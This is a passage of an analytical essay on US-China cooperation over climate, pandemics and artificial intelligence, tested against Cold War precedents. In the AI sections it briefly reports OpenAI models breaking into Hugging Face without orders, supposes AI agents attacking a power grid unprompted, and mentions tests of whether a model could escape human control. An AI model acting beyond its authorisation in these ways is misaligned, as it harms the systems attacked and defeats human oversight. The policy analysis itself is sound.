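| Climate talks | November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics work | Leaders agreed in November 2023; officials met in January 2024 |
| Talks on defense policy | January 2024 |
| Meetings on safety at sea | April 2024 |
| Talks between regional military commanders | September 2024 |

The main loss from the suspension of climate talks was the working group. Ma Jun, who directs an environmental institute in Beijing, said in the South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say* that the envoys had been about to set it up. He expected contacts outside government to suffer less, though state-affiliated universities might be affected.

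Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, began talking again before their governments had agreed to resume formal talks. They met at least three times in the first few days of the UN climate conference in Egypt that November, Bearak and Friedman (2022) report in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*. Biden and Xi met in Bali on November 14, 101 days after the suspension, and formal talks resumed that week, Kottasová reports in *Kerry*. Xie told reporters that the two sides would keep talking after the conference, including in person, according to AFP's *China's climate envoy praises 'constructive' US talks* (2022).

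Neither government left the Paris Agreement over Taiwan or stopped its own work on emissions. Biden signed the largest climate law in American history eleven days after China suspended climate talks, and China more than doubled its yearly installation of solar panels between 2022 and 2023. The suspension therefore did China very little harm, which is probably one reason Beijing chose it. Kerry said it would punish the world rather than the United States. Developing countries could have made the same complaint at the climate summit in Egypt if the suspension had continued, and this may be why climate talks resumed a year before military talks did.

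Practical cooperation continued to suffer after the freeze ended. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, and relations worsened again. When Kerry went to Beijing in July, Wang repeated that climate cooperation depended on the wider relationship (Hong Kong Free Press, *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation*, 2023). The visit produced no joint statement and no commitment to revive the working group, according to Asia Society's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda*.

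### Sunnylands and the American exit

The two governments reached an agreement that November at Sunnylands, an estate in California, a few days before Xi and Biden met near San Francisco. In the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (2023), they finally decided to start the working group. They backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and expected their own emissions from electricity to fall meaningfully within the decade. They also agreed that their next national targets, for 2035, would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas. China's earlier targets had dealt mainly with carbon dioxide.

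Argus Media's *China, US launch climate action working group* reports that Kerry and Xie launched the group by video conference. Officials met in Washington on May 8 and 9, 2024, two and a half years after Glasgow (Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action*). Five days later, Biden raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent and doubled the one on solar cells. This hit Chinese climate industries much more directly than Pelosi's visit had, but the group still met in Beijing that September and kept preparing the 2035 targets, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold meeting on enhancing climate action* (2024). Beijing had linked climate cooperation to Taiwan in 2022, but it did not link it to tariffs in 2024, when Xi was trying to steady the relationship.

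China kept its promise about the form of its target. In September 2025, during a new tariff war, Xi announced that China would cut its emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7 to 10 percent below their peak by 2035. The cut is small, but the Sunnylands statement did not specify a size. The Biden administration submitted an American target in December 2024. A month later, Trump returned to office and began withdrawing the United States from the Paris Agreement for the second time. The withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to the United Nations' notice *United States of America* (2025).

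That month Trump also ordered the government to leave 66 international organizations and treaties (WRI's *STATEMENT*, 2026). One was the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement. The United States will leave the convention on February 27, 2027 (United Nations, *United States of America*, 2026).

Contact between the leaders did not reverse this. Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 produced few agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and Climate* (2026). That month, China and 140 other countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on states' climate obligations, while the United States and seven others voted against it. In November, the United States skipped the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, for the second year. Democratic lawmakers and governors attended anyway and promised that the country would return to the Paris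 Agreement "with humility", according to Volcovici's *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (2026).

The conference failed to agree on its main text because the European Union, Britain and several countries vulnerable to climate change rejected a draft that lacked clear language on fossil fuels or finance (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). A clash between Washington and Beijing did not cause the failure. China's delegation expressed disappointment but urged countries to keep faith in the process (Global Times, *Chinese environmental official expresses 'deep disappointment' as COP31 ends without major deal*, 2026).

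Rivalry may matter more if a future American government wants to resume talks. Li Shuo of the Asia Society writes in *Climate Diplomacy with Chinese Dimensions* that China accounts for about 80 percent of the world's solar supply and more than 70 percent of its batteries and electric vehicles. He expects Beijing to ask where America will get its panels and batteries if it shuts out the main supplier. When cutting emissions was mostly a cost, each country was better off if the other cut more. Now an American decision to cut faster could enrich Chinese manufacturers, so concern over which country gains more is a bigger problem than it was in 2014.

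### Covid-19 arrives during a thaw

On January 15, 2020, Trump signed a trade agreement that paused an eighteen-month tariff war. Nine days later he publicly thanked Xi for China's transparency and its work against the new coronavirus. The thanks were premature, since police in Wuhan had reprimanded doctors for warning their colleagues. But some scientists had cooperated quickly. On January 11 the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen had released the virus's genome through an Australian colleague, and American researchers used it to design a vaccine within days. Chinese officials closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the day after the release.

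The open quarrel began in March, when the virus was spreading through the United States. Zhao Lijian suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan, and Trump began calling it the "Chinese virus". In April Trump stopped American payments to the World Health Organization, accusing it of helping China hide the outbreak.

The dispute reached the Security Council. On March 23 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had asked for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. China wanted the Council's resolution to mention the WHO, but the United States refused, and in May it blocked even an indirect reference to health agencies. On July 1, a hundred days after Guterres's appeal, the Council adopted a text that did not name the WHO. Six years earlier, the Council had unanimously passed a resolution on Ebola that about 130 countries co-sponsored,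 and American and Chinese medical teams had both worked in West Africa.

During the smallpox campaign, the WHO let the United States and the Soviet Union work together without joining each other's programs. In 2020, the WHO was one of the things the United States and China were fighting about. Trump gave formal notice of withdrawal that July, Biden canceled it on his first day in office, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back, in January 2025. One of his complaints was that China paid the WHO far less than the United States did, despite having a much larger population. The United States left a year later. The Independent reports that the WHO said the decision would make "both the United States and the world less safe".

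### The search for an origin

Scientists have two main explanations for how the pandemic began. The virus may have passed to people from animals, perhaps at a market in Wuhan, or escaped from a Wuhan laboratory that studied coronaviruses. In March 2021 a joint team of Chinese and WHO-appointed experts called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", but the WHO's director-general said the question needed more investigation. China rejected his plan for a second phase of the investigation, which included audits of laboratories. In June 2025 a WHO advisory group concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak because China had not supplied the data it requested.

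Beijing had reasons to withhold better evidence even if it would have cleared the Chinese laboratories. One was legal liability. The American state of Missouri sued China in April 2020 and won a default judgment of $24 billion in 2025. An investigation might also have exposed early mistakes by officials that were unrelated to any laboratory. Coe and Vaynman found a similar trade-off between transparency and security in arms inspections, where the risk is revealing military weakness rather than suffering legal and political damage.

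### A pandemic treaty without the United States

On May 20, 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of talks. Participating manufacturers are to give the WHO rapid access to 20 percent of their vaccines, tests and treatments in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns and provides no inspectors to investigate outbreaks. Negotiators left the details of sharing virus samples and the resulting benefits to an annex, which they had to finish before any country could sign.

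The hardest disputes were between rich countries with drug companies and poorer ones that had waited for vaccines in 2021. American negotiators took part until Trump returned to office. In the committee vote, 124 countries, including China, voted in favor, none voted against, and eleven, including Russia, abstained. The United States was absent. China also pledged $500 million to the WHO over five years, which won it some of the prestige that the United States and the Soviet Union had once competed for with smallpox vaccine.

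### Blame, domestic politics or rivalry?

Chinese concealment cannot explain the failure by itself. Officials in China also hid the outbreak of SARS, a related and deadlier virus, for months in 2003, yet American and Chinese health agencies worked together more closely afterward. But SARS killed nobody in the United States, whereas Covid-19 killed more than 350,000 Americans in 2020, an election year. That gave Trump a strong reason to direct attention to China. Xi's government also faced anger at home after the death of Li Wenliang, one of the doctors the police had reprimanded. Domestic politics fits the timing of the quarrel best, because Trump was still praising Xi when the virus was mainly a Chinese problem.

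Rivalry better explains why cooperation between the two governments did not recover, though it had also weakened that cooperation before the pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had about 47 people in Beijing when Trump first took office and about 14 by the time the pandemic began. Biden brought the United States back into the WHO and had no record from early 2020 to defend, but his relations with Beijing over the origins of the virus were hardly better than Trump's. By then each side expected the other to use any admission against it.

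The United States and China also needed each other less against COVID-19 than governments had needed one another against smallpox. Each could close its borders and develop its own vaccines, and neither was trying to eradicate the virus worldwide. A common threat gives rivals a reason to cooperate only if cooperating protects them better than acting alone, and in 2020 the leaders of both countries seem to have doubted that it would.

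Supporters of détente can fairly argue that a nine-day-old trade deal did not test their view. The cooperation that followed SARS developed over several years of calmer relations, and it had mostly faded by 2020. Covid-19 supports their view better than climate change does. On climate, the United States withdrew twice for reasons that better relations with China would not have removed.

### Chinese appeals to humanity

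Xi has spoken since 2013 of a "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase that entered China's constitution in 2018 and that he adapted to health in 2020. In November 2026 the *People's Daily* (2026), the Communist Party's newspaper, ran a headline urging that the idea guide global climate governance, and a few weeks earlier the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, had called climate change "a real risk facing humanity today", according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 November 2026* (2026). Chinese officials talk about security in similar terms. Xi's Global Security Initiative of April 2022 calls for "common" security and opposes countries seeking security at others' expense.

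American officials have mostly refused to take this language at face value. In 2018 the United States cast the only vote against a Chinese resolution in the UN Human Rights Council that included the shared-future phrase. American diplomats objected that talk of mutually beneficial cooperation would help autocratic governments. In a planning paper of November 2020, the State Department interpreted the phrase as meaning a world order remade to suit the Communist Party. Many in Washington also saw "common security" as an attack on American alliances, because Russia had used much the same argument against NATO.

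Americans were suspicious of only some appeals to humanity. In 2014 Obama had endorsed the phrase "threats facing humanity" in a statement that included a Chinese climate target. Wang's warning to Kerry gave Americans better grounds for doubt, because he said that climate cooperation served all mankind but also that it depended on how Washington treated China. Chinese officials had grounds for doubt too, having seen the United States join the Paris Agreement, leave it, rejoin and leave again.

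## The United States and China on artificial intelligence

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. They had been discussing the dangers of AI for almost three years, during which the United States had repeatedly tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China.

### The record since 2023

| Date | Talks | Result | Relations at the time |
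|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park, England | Declaration by 28 countries and the European Union | Washington had tightened chip controls two weeks earlier; Biden and Xi were about to meet |
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | No joint statement | Biden raised tariffs on Chinese goods the same day |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi meet in Lima | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Military talks had resumed; Washington tightened chip controls again two weeks later |
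| May 2026 | Trump visits Beijing | AI discussed, nothing signed | Tariff truce; Xi warned Trump about Taiwan |
| September 2026 | Xi visits Washington | Promise of a regular dialogue and an incident channel | The leaders extended the truce by two months |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | An unwritten understanding on military AI | Washington had tightened chip controls three days earlier |

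In the Bletchley declaration, which Bucknall and colleagues quote, the governments called many AI risks "inherently international in nature" but promised no particular measure. At Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about chip controls. The two sides held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

The Lima statement was more specific. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues say the two leaders also agreed not to integrate AI into nuclear command systems, but the published wording would allow AI to interpret radar warnings or recommend targets, as long as a person decided whether to fire.

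In September 2026 the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese government confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel but still called the technology AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Neither government explained which incidents would call for an alert or how much each would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described the channel as one the two sides expected to establish. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing models before release.

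The Shenzhen meeting produced even less on paper. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and that China's official account had one line about preventing security risks and keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

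The written commitments between the two governments are the Lima statement and the September promise to create a dialogue and a channel. Neither includes a way to verify compliance. Officials can test whether someone answers the channel, but if one government hid an incident, the other would learn of it only through spying or a leak.

### Did relations improve first?

In the spring of 2025 the United States and China raised tariffs on each other's goods above 100 percent. They announced no AI talks during the trade war. In May they agreed to a truce that suspended part of the tariffs for 90 days and left a 10 percent tariff in place on each side, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025). That autumn China threatened to restrict exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi then reached a broader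 deal in South Korea, described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). They returned to AI only after this deal, at their meetings in 2026, which is the order one would expect if relations must improve before the two countries can cooperate.

But relations did not improve much. At the Beijing summit in May 2026 the United States endorsed "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", but the summit led to few major deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) describes Xi as mainly wanting to extend the trade truce and gain time. His warnings about Taiwan were much the same as before. The White House left Taiwan out of its account of the visit, as The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights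 trade deals* noted. That September the leaders could extend the truce by only two months, and a relaxation that needs renewing so often is at most a thaw.

The disputes did not stop the AI talks, either. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests in September. He agreed to the incident channel without getting them. In November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers, and Xi still met Trump three days later. China had suspended climate talks over Taiwan in 2022, and in July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to the island. Yet four months later Xi agreed to the Lima statement, which also concerned nuclear weapons.

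The two governments have kept AI partly separate from their other disputes, but this separation is fragile. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, met in New York that week. If the trade truce breaks down after Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, some of the same officials will have to manage both a trade war and the AI dialogue.

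### Who gains, who can check and what it costs

The conditions that fit the Cold War cases help to explain why the two governments have agreed on so little.

| Possible agreement | Would one side gain more? | Could each side check? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear launch | No | Hardly | Almost none |
| Alerts about serious incidents | Not much | Only if a hidden incident came out | Embarrassment and some secrecy |
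| Keeping AI from helping people make biological weapons | Somewhat, because the rules would be harder on companies that let anyone download their models | Outsiders can test public models but not secret ones | Moderate |
| Limits on training new models | Yes, depending on who is ahead | Partly, through records of chip use | Very high |

The governments have agreed on the first two, which also demand the least of them. The United States adopted a policy of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions in 2022, so Biden gave up nothing at Lima. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, is just as easy to accept, because an army can decide for itself which military actions count as "major".

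Limits on training are much harder. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers how the United States and China might verify an agreement to declare any training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A joint technical office would compare the records with lists of chips and ask for access if something looked wrong. The agreement would give each side warning of what the other was doing, without capping either side's progress.

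Data centers and their power supplies are easy to find, but it is harder to see what happens inside the data centers. An inspector who learns enough to rule out cheating may also learn how the laboratory trains its models. Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's account of this trade-off and adds that AI makes it worse. Better AI lets an inspector detect more from the same records, but also work out more secrets. A laboratory can use cryptography to hide the details, but that leaves some doubt about whether it has complied, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

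Even perfect monitoring would not be enough to secure an agreement. "Verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," Daley writes. A government that expects to fall behind would want warning of its rival's training runs, but the government in the lead has no reason to give it if it thinks a lead of a few months could become permanent. An agreement is most plausible if neither side can be sure a lead would last.

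People on both sides also cite safety as a reason to go faster. Bessent says the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to pose the risks that Americans are debating, and suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace". *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026), which quotes Xu, also reports that Beijing sees calls to slow AI down as an attempt to hold China back. That suspicion is understandable after four years of American chip controls.

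### What researchers can share

Some kinds of cooperation would not require either country to slow down. Bucknall and colleagues ask which AI safety research rivals could share without helping each other too much. They warn that sharing research might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to plant a hidden flaw in software that both countries use.

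Sharing a safety method with a rival can also help the rival make its models more useful. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people prefer. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon are also risky to share, because the testers need to know something about building one.

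Bucknall and colleagues find verification methods and shared protocols more suitable for cooperation between rivals. A rival would learn little about how to build a better model from a tamper-proof record of chip use. Both sides would also have to trust the verification method, so it makes sense to design it together. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This Joint Verification Experiment helped the governments agree on how to check limits on underground tests. But relations were already good by then, so the experiment is weak evidence that enemies could do the same.

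*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes a 2024 article in which the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied when the United States helped other countries keep their nuclear weapons safe. Ding emphasizes two factors, trust and the complexity of the technology. The nuclear locks of the early 1960s were simple enough to share, but more complex safety technology requires experts to work together for a long time, which risks exposing each side's sensitive information. In the 1990s American weapons laboratories worked closely with Russian ones to secure nuclear material. The American laboratories began a similar program with China, but it ended late in the decade amid accusations that China had stolen American warhead designs.

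If Ding is right, how much détente matters depends on what the two countries want to share. They could exchange a list of warning signs or a method for reporting incidents even while relations were bad. Teaching each other how to keep a very capable model under control might require one country's researchers to examine the other's model, which neither government is likely to allow now.

Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese scientists write more papers together than scientists from any other two countries, and that since 2017 China has been the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety. Since 2023, some leading Chinese and Western scientists have met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At their March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

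Chinese companies have also begun to publish more about safety. According to one analysis that Thorbecke cites, only 3.6 percent of 857 models released between 2021 and September 2026 came with a safety report from the developer. Tencent has since published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that includes tests by outsiders, and DeepSeek hired an outside group to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. American developers publish similar reports, so the two countries can compare them. But companies choose what to publish, so neither government can treat these reports as proof of safety.

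### Where the Cold War is a poor guide

Hatz reviewed 43 works on possible lessons about AI from the history of nuclear weapons. Many critics of the comparison point out that AI is a general technology used throughout the economy, while a nuclear bomb has one main purpose. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because the differences can show which policies would fail. Several of these differences affect whether the United States and China can cooperate.

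Private companies build most of the leading AI models. When Kennedy agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the government owned the weapons and could stop the tests itself. An American president who promised to limit AI training would need a law or some other way to make companies obey. A government may also learn of an accident too late to warn its rival. In the summer of 2026, AI models made by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without orders from any American or Chinese official.

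Companies can also ask for limits, which the makers of nuclear bombs rarely did. Roytburg reports that in September 2026 the heads of two American rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then developing ways for governments to verify each other's promises. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Others in the industry suspect that the rules the two men want would favor a few rich companies, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg publicly disagreed with their call for limits.

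Restraint on AI puts more money at stake than restraint on most Cold War weapons did. A government could stop atmospheric nuclear tests without giving up medical research or economic growth. But the same AI model can help a chemist, a software company and an army, so a limit on one use may hurt the others. These overlapping uses also make a rival's intentions harder to judge, since a new data center could just as easily be meant for customers as for war.

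The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against nuclear proliferation because most of the restrictions fell on third countries. Washington and Beijing both want to keep terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, and *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's account of the September talks mentions working together to prevent misuse. But many Chinese companies let anyone download their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best ones closed, so a ban on releasing powerful models for download would hurt Chinese companies more than American ones.

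It would also annoy many other governments. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them major Western democracies. Pakistan, one of the founders, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". When Hugging Face tried to use closed American models to defend itself against an attack, their safeguards blocked it, so it used an open Chinese model instead. This weakens the case for a simple ban, though the same model could also help an attacker.

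### Stabilize relations first

The case for improving relations first is stronger for AI than for smallpox or the ozone layer. Serious limits on AI would require each side to reveal sensitive information, and a government that feared war over Taiwan would worry that inspectors were identifying targets to attack. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, said in Paris in February 2025 that worsening relations were hurting efforts to manage AI's risks.

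Some Chinese scholars see the summits of 2026 as a start. A center at Fudan University (2026) wrote that the Beijing meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said that plans for more contact between working-level officials and between the two militaries could make stability more durable than personal diplomacy alone (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

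The main problem with waiting for détente is that the disputes over Taiwan and trade may not ease before AI systems become much more dangerous. Good relations would also not solve the problem of verifying compliance, as the Soviet biological weapons program showed.

### Protect a few subjects now

Without détente, the two governments could still pick a few dangers and keep discussing them whatever else happens. The obvious candidates are AI's role in nuclear launch decisions, AI help with biological weapons, and serious AI incidents, because neither government gains much by ignoring them. The Lima statement offers some support for this approach, since neither government publicly withdrew it during the trade war of 2025, though keeping it required nothing of them.

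A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even to governments that expect to compete for decades. If AI agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power grid without orders, Chinese officials might assume that Washington was behind it. A quick warning from Washington, with enough technical detail to help stop the agents, could prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have to believe the warning, and a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. The channel would work better if the two sides agreed in advance on what evidence to provide.

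China could still suspend the channel over Taiwan, as it has suspended others. Both governments could commit in writing to keeping the channel open during a crisis, when they would most need it, but neither has said it will.

### Rely on national interest

Thorbecke (2026) argues in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that appealing to each side's self-interest may achieve more than an agreement imposed from the top. China's leaders can worry about a machine that nobody controls without believing that AI could cause human extinction. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI. According to Thorbecke, it dealt mainly with cyberattacks and threats to social stability, such as faked videos and foreign influence, and did not mention extinction. The Communist Party would lose power if it lost control of AI systems, and that may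 be a better reason to act than an appeal to humanity.

Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), but his administration proposed the US-China channel for AI incidents. The channel serves each side's own interests, as most of the Cold War agreements did.

This approach is weakest where national interest favors taking risks. If each government thinks winning the race would make it permanently safe, it has a selfish reason to continue. It has a selfish reason to stop only if it believes the winner would suffer too, as in a nuclear winter. Some Chinese technologists make that argument. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said that AI systems able to improve themselves would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe.

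### Put the lead over China first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this position in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought that AI systems might soon do AI research themselves, and that the resulting superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He considered a treaty with China unrealistic while the race was close, because a country could break it and pull ahead within months. He thought a large American lead would be safer. The United States could use part of that lead to make its systems safe, and once China knew it could not win, offer it a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits.

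His argument addresses a weakness in the others. If a small lead is decisive and cheating is easy, neither good relations nor a hotline will keep governments from racing. Some research Hatz reviews also finds that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous, because each has a reason to cut corners.

Gideon Futerman, writing as Deogin, replied in *Against Aschenbrenner* that Aschenbrenner's argument helps create the race it describes. If experts tell officials that the other country is the main danger, the national-security framing is more likely to prevail, and Sears's history suggests that international control will then fail. Futerman also objected that Aschenbrenner dismissed cooperation too quickly. This does not prove that China would agree to limits, but if Aschenbrenner is wrong about China, following his advice would make the error harder to discover.

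Whether a lead can last matters more than either man's view of Chinese intentions. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz summarizes, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project and concluded that even extreme secrecy would leave rivals close behind, with little time for safety research. If so, the United States would never get the comfortable lead that Aschenbrenner wants. Even if it did, China might refuse an American offer and work harder, as Stalin did after the Baruch Plan. Aschenbrenner would answer that Stalin expected to catch up within a few years, while China could not. But if China believed it could not catch up, it might also attack the data centers before it was too late.

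### Was Sears right to call AI a failure?

Sears counted AI as a failure of macrosecuritization in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT and made AI a major public issue. Few heads of government had discussed AI as a threat to humanity by then, and the United States and China were already competing over chips.

People with authority have since made the framing of AI as a threat to humanity far more prominent. In May 2023 hundreds of scientists and executives, including some from China, signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Beijing also added the risk of losing control of AI to its main framework on AI safety, and officials recently announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, Thorbecke reports.

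US-Chinese cooperation on AI still fails Sears's test, however. He asked whether states had done enough to reduce the danger, and a dialogue and an unfinished alert channel are not extraordinary measures. The failure also fits his first variable, whether the great powers think the distribution of power is stable. Neither Washington nor Beijing does, and both expect AI to change it.

Rivalry explains less of the American position. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. In Shenzhen he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump was friendly to Xi throughout these months, but friendlier relations do not help much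 if a leader doubts that the danger exists, and that doubt falls under the third of Sears's variables. The United States also refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, as did its ally Britain, while China signed it.

The theory explains the cooperation that did occur less well. Sears expected the national-security framing to make great powers put their own advantage first. Yet Bessent described the incident channel as a matter of national security, and in one interview he both praised the understanding on military AI and defended the American lead over China. So far the national-security framing has ruled out only those limits on AI that would require large sacrifices.

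Britain wants to revive the idea that AI concerns all of humanity, this time with a wider group of countries. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Trump and Xi have both accepted human control in principle, so they might sign a general statement about it. Independent checks would require much more of them, and neither the United States nor China has yet let the other inspect an AI laboratory.
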